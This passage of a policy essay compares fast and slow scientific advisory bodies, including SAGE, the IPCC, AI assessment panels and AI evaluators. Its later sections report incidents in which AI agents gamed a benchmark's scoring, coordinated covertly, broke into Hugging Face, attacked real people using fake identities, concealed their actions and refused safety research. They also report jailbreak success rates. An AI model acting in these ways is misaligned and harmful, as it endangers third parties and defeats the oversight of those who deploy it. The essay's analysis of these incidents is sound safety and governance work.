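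Officials published the names on 4 May and began releasing a large batch of minutes at the end of that month. By then SAGE had been advising on COVID-19 for four months. After seeing the list, critics also complained that SAGE had many modelers and government employees and too few people who had run local outbreak control.

SAGE also lacked one of Guston's conditions. Scientists and officials took part, and a secretariat in the Government Office for Science mediated between them. But SAGE answered only to the government, and no scientific body outside government had a formal role in choosing its members or checking its work. It was closer to an expert committee with unusually good access. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, whose first meeting, in May 2020, was public. It was more open than SAGE, but it campaigned for particular policies,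 so it was not a boundary organization either.

Publishing SAGE's minutes made it easier to see when ministers and scientists disagreed. On 21 September 2020, SAGE advised ministers to consider introducing a short national lockdown immediately. The government chose milder restrictions, then imposed a four-week lockdown in England from 5 November. The minutes, published on 12 October, showed that the claim to be "following the science" did not describe the choice of milder restrictions. Without the minutes, SAGE would have shared the blame for advice it hadn't given.

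*Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking*, by Oliver and Pearce for the British Academy, notes that, according to political science, officials' use of evidence depends on perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy as well as research methods. SAGE had all three with ministers for much of 2020, but its advice still did not prevail that September. Ministers also had to consider jobs, schools and their own party, and no advisory body could have removed those concerns.

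In its November 2025 report on these decisions, the public inquiry into the pandemic credited SAGE with giving good advice at great speed but criticized the government for failing to set it clear objectives. It is hard to advise on closing schools without knowing whether the aim is to protect hospitals, minimize deaths or keep the economy open.

### Does trust make a body faster?

The four bodies provide little evidence that boundary organizations can answer quickly once people trust them. Supporters often argue that they can, though they also say the organizations take years to build.

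| Body | Age at the time | Task | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEI | 17 years | Reanalyze two pollution studies | 39 months |
| IPCC | 28 years | Special report on 1.5°C | 30 months |
| OTA | 11 years | Review of lie detectors | 8 months |
| SAGE | 11 years since its first use | Regular advice on COVID-19 | Days |

The oldest and most firmly established bodies were the slowest. The comparison is rough, because auditing the records of thousands of people is a bigger job than summarizing a few modeling papers. The work involved and the number of people who had to agree seem to explain the turnaround times much better than trust does. SAGE, the fastest, answered to only one side and faced the loudest complaints about its independence.

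Being accountable to both sides can slow an organization down. HEI had to satisfy critics and the original researchers before its team could start work, and the IPCC can't publish a summary while any government objects to a sentence. The other formats were fast mostly because of preparation. World Weather Attribution had its method reviewed in advance, rapid response services rely on finished reviews, and neither needed to answer to two opposing sides.

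Trust helped HEI start work that others might not have been able to do. Harvard offered HEI confidential records that the university had refused to make public, and HEI took the rules for the project from a smaller reanalysis it had run earlier in the decade. But a good reputation did not protect OTA, which Congress closed within a year of an election despite having respected its work for two decades.

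Besides building a reputation, a boundary organization could make practical arrangements in advance. If HEI had already had a standard agreement on confidential data and a list of research teams checked for conflicts of interest, it could have avoided most of the 11 months before the analysis began. The analysis and review would still have taken more than two years.

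## International AI panels and their short reports

Two groups of scientists now write international assessments of AI for governments. Neither lets governments vote on the wording, so both avoid the IPCC's line-by-line negotiation. Both still decided a yearly report was too slow and now publish shorter documents between the yearly ones.

### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

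At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to support the International AI Safety Report. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page on the project's rules, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

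The report covers general-purpose AI, or systems that can do many kinds of tasks, and doesn't recommend policies. It is meant to help officials with what the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

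Bengio and about 30 writers control the content. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society, and decide which comments to accept. The nominees give "technical feedback only", so none can block a sentence. Under the rules, the writers must explain where and why experts disagree, and may record dissenting views.

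Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated experts for the first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Some were professors, and others worked for governments, including at the US Department of Commerce. The United States declined to back the 2026 report, so only 29 countries nominated someone (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). One government's objection can hold up an IPCC summary, but the 2026 report still came out, though without the support of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

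The British government still has a large role. Its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio wrote in the 2025 report that Britain had agreed to give the scientists complete independence, but governments can influence a report through the staff and money they provide.

### Why the team added Key Updates

The first full report was out of date before it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication the following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a chair's note acknowledging that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach.

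AI systems kept improving through 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), the report's leaders describe a study that measured software tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The longest tasks that the best systems could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes in January to more than two hours in August. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% over roughly the same period.

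The team responded with two Key Updates, both by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) and both under the main title *International AI Safety Report 2025*. In his foreword to the first, Bengio writes that important changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. That update covers what AI systems can do and the risks that had changed most. The second covers technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk. The Australian government dates the first to 15 October 2025 (*First key update*, 2025) and the second to 25 November (*Second key update*, 2025). The next full report followed on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

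Each update is about a tenth as long as a full report. The table counts the writers, except Bengio, and the outside reviewers and commenters thanked in each document. It leaves out the government nominees and senior advisers, who are listed in all four documents.

| Document | Subjects | Writers | Outside reviewers thanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report, January 2025 | Capabilities, a wide range of risks, risk management | 30 | 34 organizations and 6 people |
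| First Key Update, October 2025 | Capabilities and several related risks | 18 | 5 people |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | 13 | 3 people |
| Full report, February 2026 | Capabilities, risks from the most advanced systems, risk management | 33 | 48 organizations and about 70 people |

The updates had fewer outside reviewers for their length than the 2026 full report. At that report's ratio of reviewers to text, each update would have had about a dozen. The updates' acknowledgments may be incomplete, because the Australian pages list four Australian organizations as contributors to both updates. But all four also reviewed the 2026 full report, so that may be why the pages list them.

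The team therefore saved most of the time by covering less, using fewer writers and consulting fewer outsiders. The updates were also fast partly because the team was preparing the 2026 report at the same time, so its writers, advisers and government nominees were already in place.

### How current and how reliable the updates were

A yearly schedule can leave officials with a report whose newest evidence is more than a year old. The 2026 report used evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old when it came out. If the team publishes once a year with the same delay, the newest evidence in the latest report will be between 2 and 14 months old on a random day, or 8 months on average. With a new document every four months, the range would be 2 to 6 months and the average 4. For comparison, Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that developers replace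 a family of models every six to nine months.

The actual schedule was less even. Officials had no update for more than eight months after the January 2025 report, and then got two updates and a full report within four months. No update appears to have followed the 2026 report. The Australian government still listed only two updates when it revised its pages in June 2026. By December, the newest evidence in the 2026 report was a year old.

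The 2026 report provides a rough check on the updates and confirms their main points. The second update found that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, which are plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and the full report gives the same number. In October, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a small number of studies had found models recognizing that they were being tested. In February, the full report described this as more common. The October update found little overall effect on jobs. The February report also found little overall effect, but added early signs of falling demand for junior workers in some occupations, such as writing.

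These comparisons show that the team didn't have to reverse its main conclusions a few months later. They are weak evidence that the conclusions were correct, because Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of both updates and the full report, and researchers published little new evidence in the ten weeks between the second update and the full report.

Short documents can also confuse readers who compare them. In the October update, the best AI agents can complete tasks that take a person more than two hours, but in the February report the figure is about half an hour. The February figure is lower because it covers tasks that agents complete reliably, while the October figure covers tasks they complete in half of their attempts. An official who read only the highlights of each could easily miss that the measures differ.

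### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members come from any one country. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

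The panel must write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for all member states. It may also write thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on subjects it chooses.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to work quickly because the first Dialogue began on 6 July 2026. It published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, 120 days after its first meeting, leaving governments five days to read it before the Dialogue. The report covers seven broad areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. A team writing a rapid review often needs 120 days to answer one narrow question.

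The panel called the report preliminary and said it would update it during the year. On its web page for the *Preliminary Report*, the panel warns that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to act has passed, a problem that resembles the "evidence dilemma". The panel plans to publish its next annual report for a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he compares this schedule with those of two older scientific panels, the IPCC and its equivalent on biodiversity, which take at least three years per cycle and so give reviewers time to check drafts thoroughly. He adds that the AI panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

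### A brief on one incident

The panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its security tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's page for the brief lists its evidence as the two companies' disclosures, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models.

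METR had published its investigation in August, so the panel could concentrate on interpreting the findings. But the brief would also lack any facts that the companies left out and METR didn't find.

The brief's main conclusion is that, although OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the agents, this doesn't show that people will be able to control more capable ones. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen. It also reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, and presents their methods as options rather than recommendations.

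The publicity was less cautious than the brief. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), includes the same limits but also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Xinhua put that claim in its headline, *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). One incident can show a way that safeguards fail, but not how often they fail. Most people who saw the headline will not have read the brief's limits.

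The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders could have it during their annual week of meetings in New York. The press release describes no outside review, though an unedited brief could still have been reviewed. The panel promised to post later versions on the same page and keep the earlier ones available. At the end of September, the first version was still the only one.

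Numbered versions suit a brief like this because the known facts of an incident can change as investigators learn more. They help only if the panel issues updates and explains what changed, as living-review teams do.

The incident also shows how quickly a full assessment can become outdated. The Safety Report had concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. The incident didn't disprove this, because the report was describing a loss of control with no clear path to regaining it, and people stopped the agents. But Bengio, who led the February report, said in the September press release that the three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. An official who had read only the February summary would probably have thought such an event was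 further away.

### The panel's independence and methods

Soon after the preliminary report came out, researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that outsiders had no way to check whether anyone controlled the panel, but did not claim that anyone did.

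They point out that the panel hasn't explained how it weighs evidence, chooses priorities or decides what to write when its members disagree. Its mandate is to record disagreement as well as consensus, but the report presents a broad consensus and notes only that no member endorses every point. Forty experts from different fields and regions must disagree about a good deal. If 35 of them think a risk is serious and five don't, an official should know that and the reasons for it.

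Tucker and colleagues also argue that the UN panel's report relies on evidence it tells readers to be careful with. The report notes that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. Some of this is unavoidable, because developers have the best access to their own models. The Safety Report uses such evidence too. Its second Key Update, for example, used developers' figures to conclude that attackers given ten tries can get past a model's safeguards about half the time. But the Safety Report marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see which claims depend on them. The UN panel could do the same with very little effort.

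Funding and conflicts of interest are another concern. The report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The panel's *FAQ* states that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish those declarations, and want a standing committee that can require members to withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict.

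The panel does better on independence from governments. Its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the UN staff who support it don't direct its scientific work. Governments therefore can't edit the text, a point Tucker and colleagues had called unclear. It is still unclear who controls the staff, because the UN's digital technology office coordinates them and has its own policy goals. According to Oweke, governments had wanted several UN agencies to provide the support instead. The staff do include people from two other UN agencies.

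The rules are vague because the governments that created the panel could not agree on them. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run, while richer countries opposed any government influence. They settled on a resolution that doesn't explain how the panel should write its rules. At the IPCC, the member governments decide the rules together.

Most of the changes critics want would not slow the panel down much. Recording disagreement might even save time, because members could describe a dispute instead of negotiating wording that everyone accepts. Publishing summaries of every meeting and replies to every expert comment would take longer, and the panel might reasonably do that only for its annual reports.

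The critique discloses that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Her role there makes the criticism harder to dismiss as hostility to the idea of a panel.

### The choice and framing of the case

Three of the same researchers criticized the brief in October, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They ask why the panel chose this incident over others, and why it treated the incident as a problem with AI agents. In their view, the agents did what their designers had set them up to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts were predictable because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, blocked the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They would therefore have focused on the company's security and legal liability.

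Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The brief includes a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behavior and don't imply a humanlike mind. They think the rest of the brief doesn't always follow this note, for example when it compares the agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning", a term from psychology.

The framing affects which policy seems natural. A minister who thinks the company was careless might require better security and make developers pay for damage, while one who thinks the training method produces agents that break rules might fund research into training or restrict how companies use such agents. In the second case, better security alone would be a temporary solution.

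The critics have a stronger case about emphasis than about substance. The panel's press release says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and the brief discusses liability, though it stresses how hard it would be to apply to advanced AI. The critics' account also doesn't explain the behavior described in the press release, which says current training can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions. Calling this behavior misaligned doesn't excuse the company that trained the agents, and even if the company is entirely to blame, a regulator still needs to know whether agents trained the same way will do this elsewhere.

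World Weather Attribution has a written rule for deciding which disasters to study, but the panel has published no rule for choosing the subjects of its briefs. If it writes only about dramatic incidents at well-known companies, officials may think these are the most common harms. It would help if the panel published a short list of criteria, such as the number of people affected and whether the lesson applies to other companies, and if each brief included a sentence naming the other subjects the panel considered.

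A team that publishes within weeks also has to settle on an interpretation before others can challenge it. The critics replied 15 days after the brief came out. A second version could include the critics' interpretation next to the panel's, as a first step toward showing disagreement openly.

### Separate fast and slow tracks

In August 2024, a year before the UN created its panel, researchers proposed two linked assessments of AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, had brought the researchers together. The UN would lead a broad assessment, covering the full range of AI's risks and open to as many countries as possible. Independent scientists would write a narrower one about the most advanced systems.

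These two tracks differ mainly in how many subjects and countries they cover. The narrow track would probably also be faster, because a small group writing about one subject can usually publish sooner than a body that must represent every region.

Governments have ended up with something close to this. The 2026 Safety Report dropped subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. But the UN panel, despite its broader scope, produced the fast brief on the Hugging Face incident, while the Safety Report appears to have published no update in the ten months after February 2026.

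Each body has instead set up its own fast and slow tracks. This is simpler to run, since the same members and staff can write both kinds of report, but if a brief written in two months contains a serious mistake, opponents can use it to attack the annual report as well. Separate bodies would limit that damage, and one could check the other's work.

That check would currently be weaker than it looks, because the two bodies share people. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's staff, was also the UN's nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel for the 2025 edition. The overlap helps the two bodies avoid duplicating work, but if one misjudges something, the other may well do the same.

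Quick briefs are easier to trust if a slower report later checks them. In its May 2027 report, the panel could list the main claims in each brief, mark which ones still held and explain any that didn't. After several years, these checks would show how often the briefs were right, which is not a routine part of any of the formats in health or environmental policy. They would take up a few pages a year. Reviewers who had no part in writing the briefs should do the checking, since authors tend to judge their own work generously.

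### Effects on decisions

The available evidence links these documents to meetings, but there is no clear evidence yet that any of them changed a government's decision. The team timed both full Safety Reports to come out shortly before international AI summits, in Paris in February 2025 and in India a year later. The UN's first Dialogue brought together all 193 member states and was "informed by" the panel's report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Two days after the panel released its brief, Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI.

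The reports reach senior people at the right time, which many slower environmental policy assessments did not. But having a report at a meeting doesn't necessarily change what anyone does. The reports may have changed how officials understand AI, for example by teaching them that models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Nobody seems to have measured this kind of influence, which is called conceptual use.

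The IPCC's report on 1.5°C had a traceable effect partly because governments had asked for it and Britain had a decision to make. The two AI bodies mostly choose their own questions, so no particular minister is waiting for the answer. Governments could ask the UN panel for a brief on a decision they already expect to make, such as whether to require companies to report AI incidents. If they also wrote down beforehand what they planned to do, as officials in Uganda did for the country's rapid response service, it would be much easier to tell whether the brief changed their plans.

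## Model tests and incident investigations under a deadline

The UN panel and the Safety Report interpret evidence that others produced. Much of it comes from a few evaluators who test AI models, often in the weeks before release, or investigate after something has gone wrong. Like outbreak investigators, these evaluators can't wait for complete data. But they usually depend on the organization they are examining for nearly everything they study, which most outbreak investigators don't.

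### Testing a model before release

The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. A developer gives them access to a nearly finished model. Staff give the model tasks, such as finding flaws in software, compare its results with those of older models, and send the findings to the developer, which can still change the product.

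Testers often get a slightly different model from the one released to the public. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 model together, their version lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned to include in the release. Such a test can show what a model is able to do, but it gives little evidence of how well the released version refuses harmful requests.

Testers can also have a quick effect. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI later found two security flaws in the released version, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. Policy advice rarely works this fast. In this case there was little to argue about because CAISI had demonstrated the flaws, and OpenAI could fix them without anyone else's agreement.

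In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In 2025, METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release. That was sufficient time to judge whether the model was capable enough to pose three kinds of severe risk, based on an estimate that it could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR did not assess whether the model's behavior matched its developer's intentions, or whether people could misuse it to make weapons. Under the framework, the government may get less than a month.

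Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Because the Commission doesn't need an invitation, its authority is closer to NIOSH's right to enter a workplace than to an Epi-Aid.

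The three governments draw on some of the same expertise. METR is a partner of AISI, belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Sharing expertise saves time, but a blind spot in METR's methods could affect all three.

### Two published government evaluations

Testers don't need early access when anyone can download the model. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The newest, V3.1, had been public for 40 days. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and compared the DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

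The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The difference is large enough to be convincing for that technique, but a more determined attacker might do much better against the American models. CAISI answers to a government that competes with China, and the commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. Officials elsewhere can use the measurements without accepting that conclusion.

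AISI tried to answer a harder question, whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed sabotage. However, that version and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused to do the safety research.

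An open refusal is less dangerous than hidden sabotage because the company can see it. But it weakens the test, since a model can't sabotage a task it refuses. The number of completed tasks matters a great deal when the test finds no sabotage. If a model completes 100 tasks without sabotaging any, its true rate of sabotage could still be about 3%. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would produce about 300 sabotaged results.

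Souly and colleagues published on 1 April 2026, more than four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. By then METR (2026) had published a review of Anthropic's risk report on the next version, Opus 4.6. A developer that gives testers early access can learn the results in time to use them, but everyone else may not see them until a newer model is out.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

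OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident, according to Fortune (2026). They reached an agreement on 29 July and published 28 days later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days in total and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

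The original plan was for two days. The team began with about 285 transcripts, or records of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That search was likely to miss agents that read the messages but attacked nobody. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts. METR reports that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report. Stopping after two days would have given the public a noticeably worse account.

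To test how complete its data were, the team also picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages. Teams writing rapid reviews could run a similar check by seeing whether their search finds a few studies they already know are relevant.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available. Many contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, reading 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 working years.

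The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two data sets. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR found no sign that the model lied but could not rule out that it had. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would be a sensible check, if the company's confidentiality rules allow it.

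Even so, the investigation seems to have corrected the first account. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI initially explained the incident as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the software scored their answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. A company that believed the first explanation might protect the solutions better but leave the agents with the same reason to cheat.

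The agreement left out some of the most important questions, including how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how training had produced the agents' behavior. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents compromised more of its own systems after that. The team was to answer seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had published the day before the agreement, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behavior. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model, so the team couldn't repeat the events with one condition changed. As a result, the report explains what the agents did better than why they did it.

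METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work, and METR stated that no removal left unmarked in the report mattered to its conclusions. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its findings. The CDC's disease detectives also need an invitation, but the health department that invites them is seldom the suspected source of the outbreak.

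The report did have some effect. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the assessment had informed its own analysis, and the UN panel relied on it for its first brief.

According to The Decoder, shortly before the investigation began, METR had urged companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Companies could also agree on data access and redaction rules beforehand, so outside investigators don't have to negotiate them while the company is still repairing its systems.

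### The UK institute's own incident

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models with some safety filters turned off and access to the internet, to learn what they could do in the wrong hands. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test, and AISI had to investigate itself.

The staff traced the transfers to agents acting against real people and organizations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 such actions by two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents also created fake identities to pressure the person who ran the project to accept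 the code. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

AISI disclosed the incident, including its own mistakes, within nine days. Cyber Daily reports that staff had set up the tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more extreme approaches. Staff had also assumed that they didn't need to tell the models to leave outsiders alone.

On 23 October, 87 days after noticing the transfers, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Unlike METR's team, AISI held its own records and could still run the model, so it replayed the scenario under different conditions. In some replays, staff told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it frequently described such an attack as harmful. This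 makes it unlikely that the model had simply failed to realize a real person was involved.

The inquiry's weakness is that AISI examined its own test, which gave it a reason to concentrate on the model's faults rather than its own supervision. AISI's early admission of mistakes counts in its favor, but an outside team would be better placed to judge whether the institute should have allowed open internet access.

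Both incidents grew out of tests with tasks that agents couldn't complete as instructed. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs have this problem. Evaluators could prevent many such incidents by having someone solve each task before the test, but proving that a hacking task has a solution can be slow. A quicker precaution would be to let agents report that a task is impossible and accept that as a valid answer.

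### Evidence the public can't see

Outside evaluators learn more when a company lets them inside, but the company may then control what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows how widely access and freedom to publish can differ. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That is about 28 weeks of one person's work, roughly what the private company described earlier needed for a typical systematic review.

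METR had exceptional access to Anthropic's data, including details of how Anthropic trains its models, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, according to METR's description quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the arrangement employee-like access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Part of the public evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models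 from all developers gave 1.4. An official who saw only the headline figure would not know how much it depends on these choices.

METR thought most of its best evidence was elsewhere, and Anthropic redacted most of that evidence. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. This concern is reasonable, since the details might help others build more capable models sooner, but readers can't check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

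METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The undisclosed evidence included estimates of progress in training methods and details of what might slow research down. Readers can therefore see how far they are relying on METR's judgment, but they can't judge the withheld evidence for themselves.

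METR's earlier redactions mattered less. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 evaluation, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. In little more than a year, METR gained much deeper access but could publish a smaller share of what it learned.

Inside access still gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the true speedup was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from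 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

That review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it discussed. METR had already assessed a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September. An earlier review was also slow. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a survey. Reviewing a company's claim after publication is useful for the next report, but by then officials have had the unreviewed version for months.

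Anthropic also dropped a planned check from the November assessment before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Relying on companies for access can influence a report even when they don't edit it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR let companies withdraw silently, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor important to its assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but silent withdrawal creates the same problem as unpublished drug trials, because readers can't tell whether a company dropped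 out because it expected a bad result.

METR can avoid these terms when it tests models that anyone can download. It lists three assessments done with no company involvement, all of Chinese models. For an unreleased American model, a government body could read the full evidence and state publicly whether that evidence supports the evaluator's conclusion. The Health Effects Institute did a much more thorough version of this when it had a new team reanalyze confidential health records. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be quicker but would probably make companies less willing to let evaluators in.

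### How a hurried test misleads

Evaluators with good access can still get a misleading result if they have little time, and the most common cause is too little effort. The second Key Update found that ten tries get past a model's safeguards about half the time. If every try has the same chance of success, that chance is about 7%, since 0.93^10 is about 0.5. A tester who made one try per request would report that the safeguards work about 93% of the time, even though they would fail against about half of the attackers who tried ten times.

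Tools, instructions and computing budgets make a similar difference. Evaluators therefore give models several attempts and suitable tools, run older models under the same conditions and treat the result as a minimum. AISI also turns off safety filters so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The July incident showed that this is risky when the test isn't isolated from the internet.

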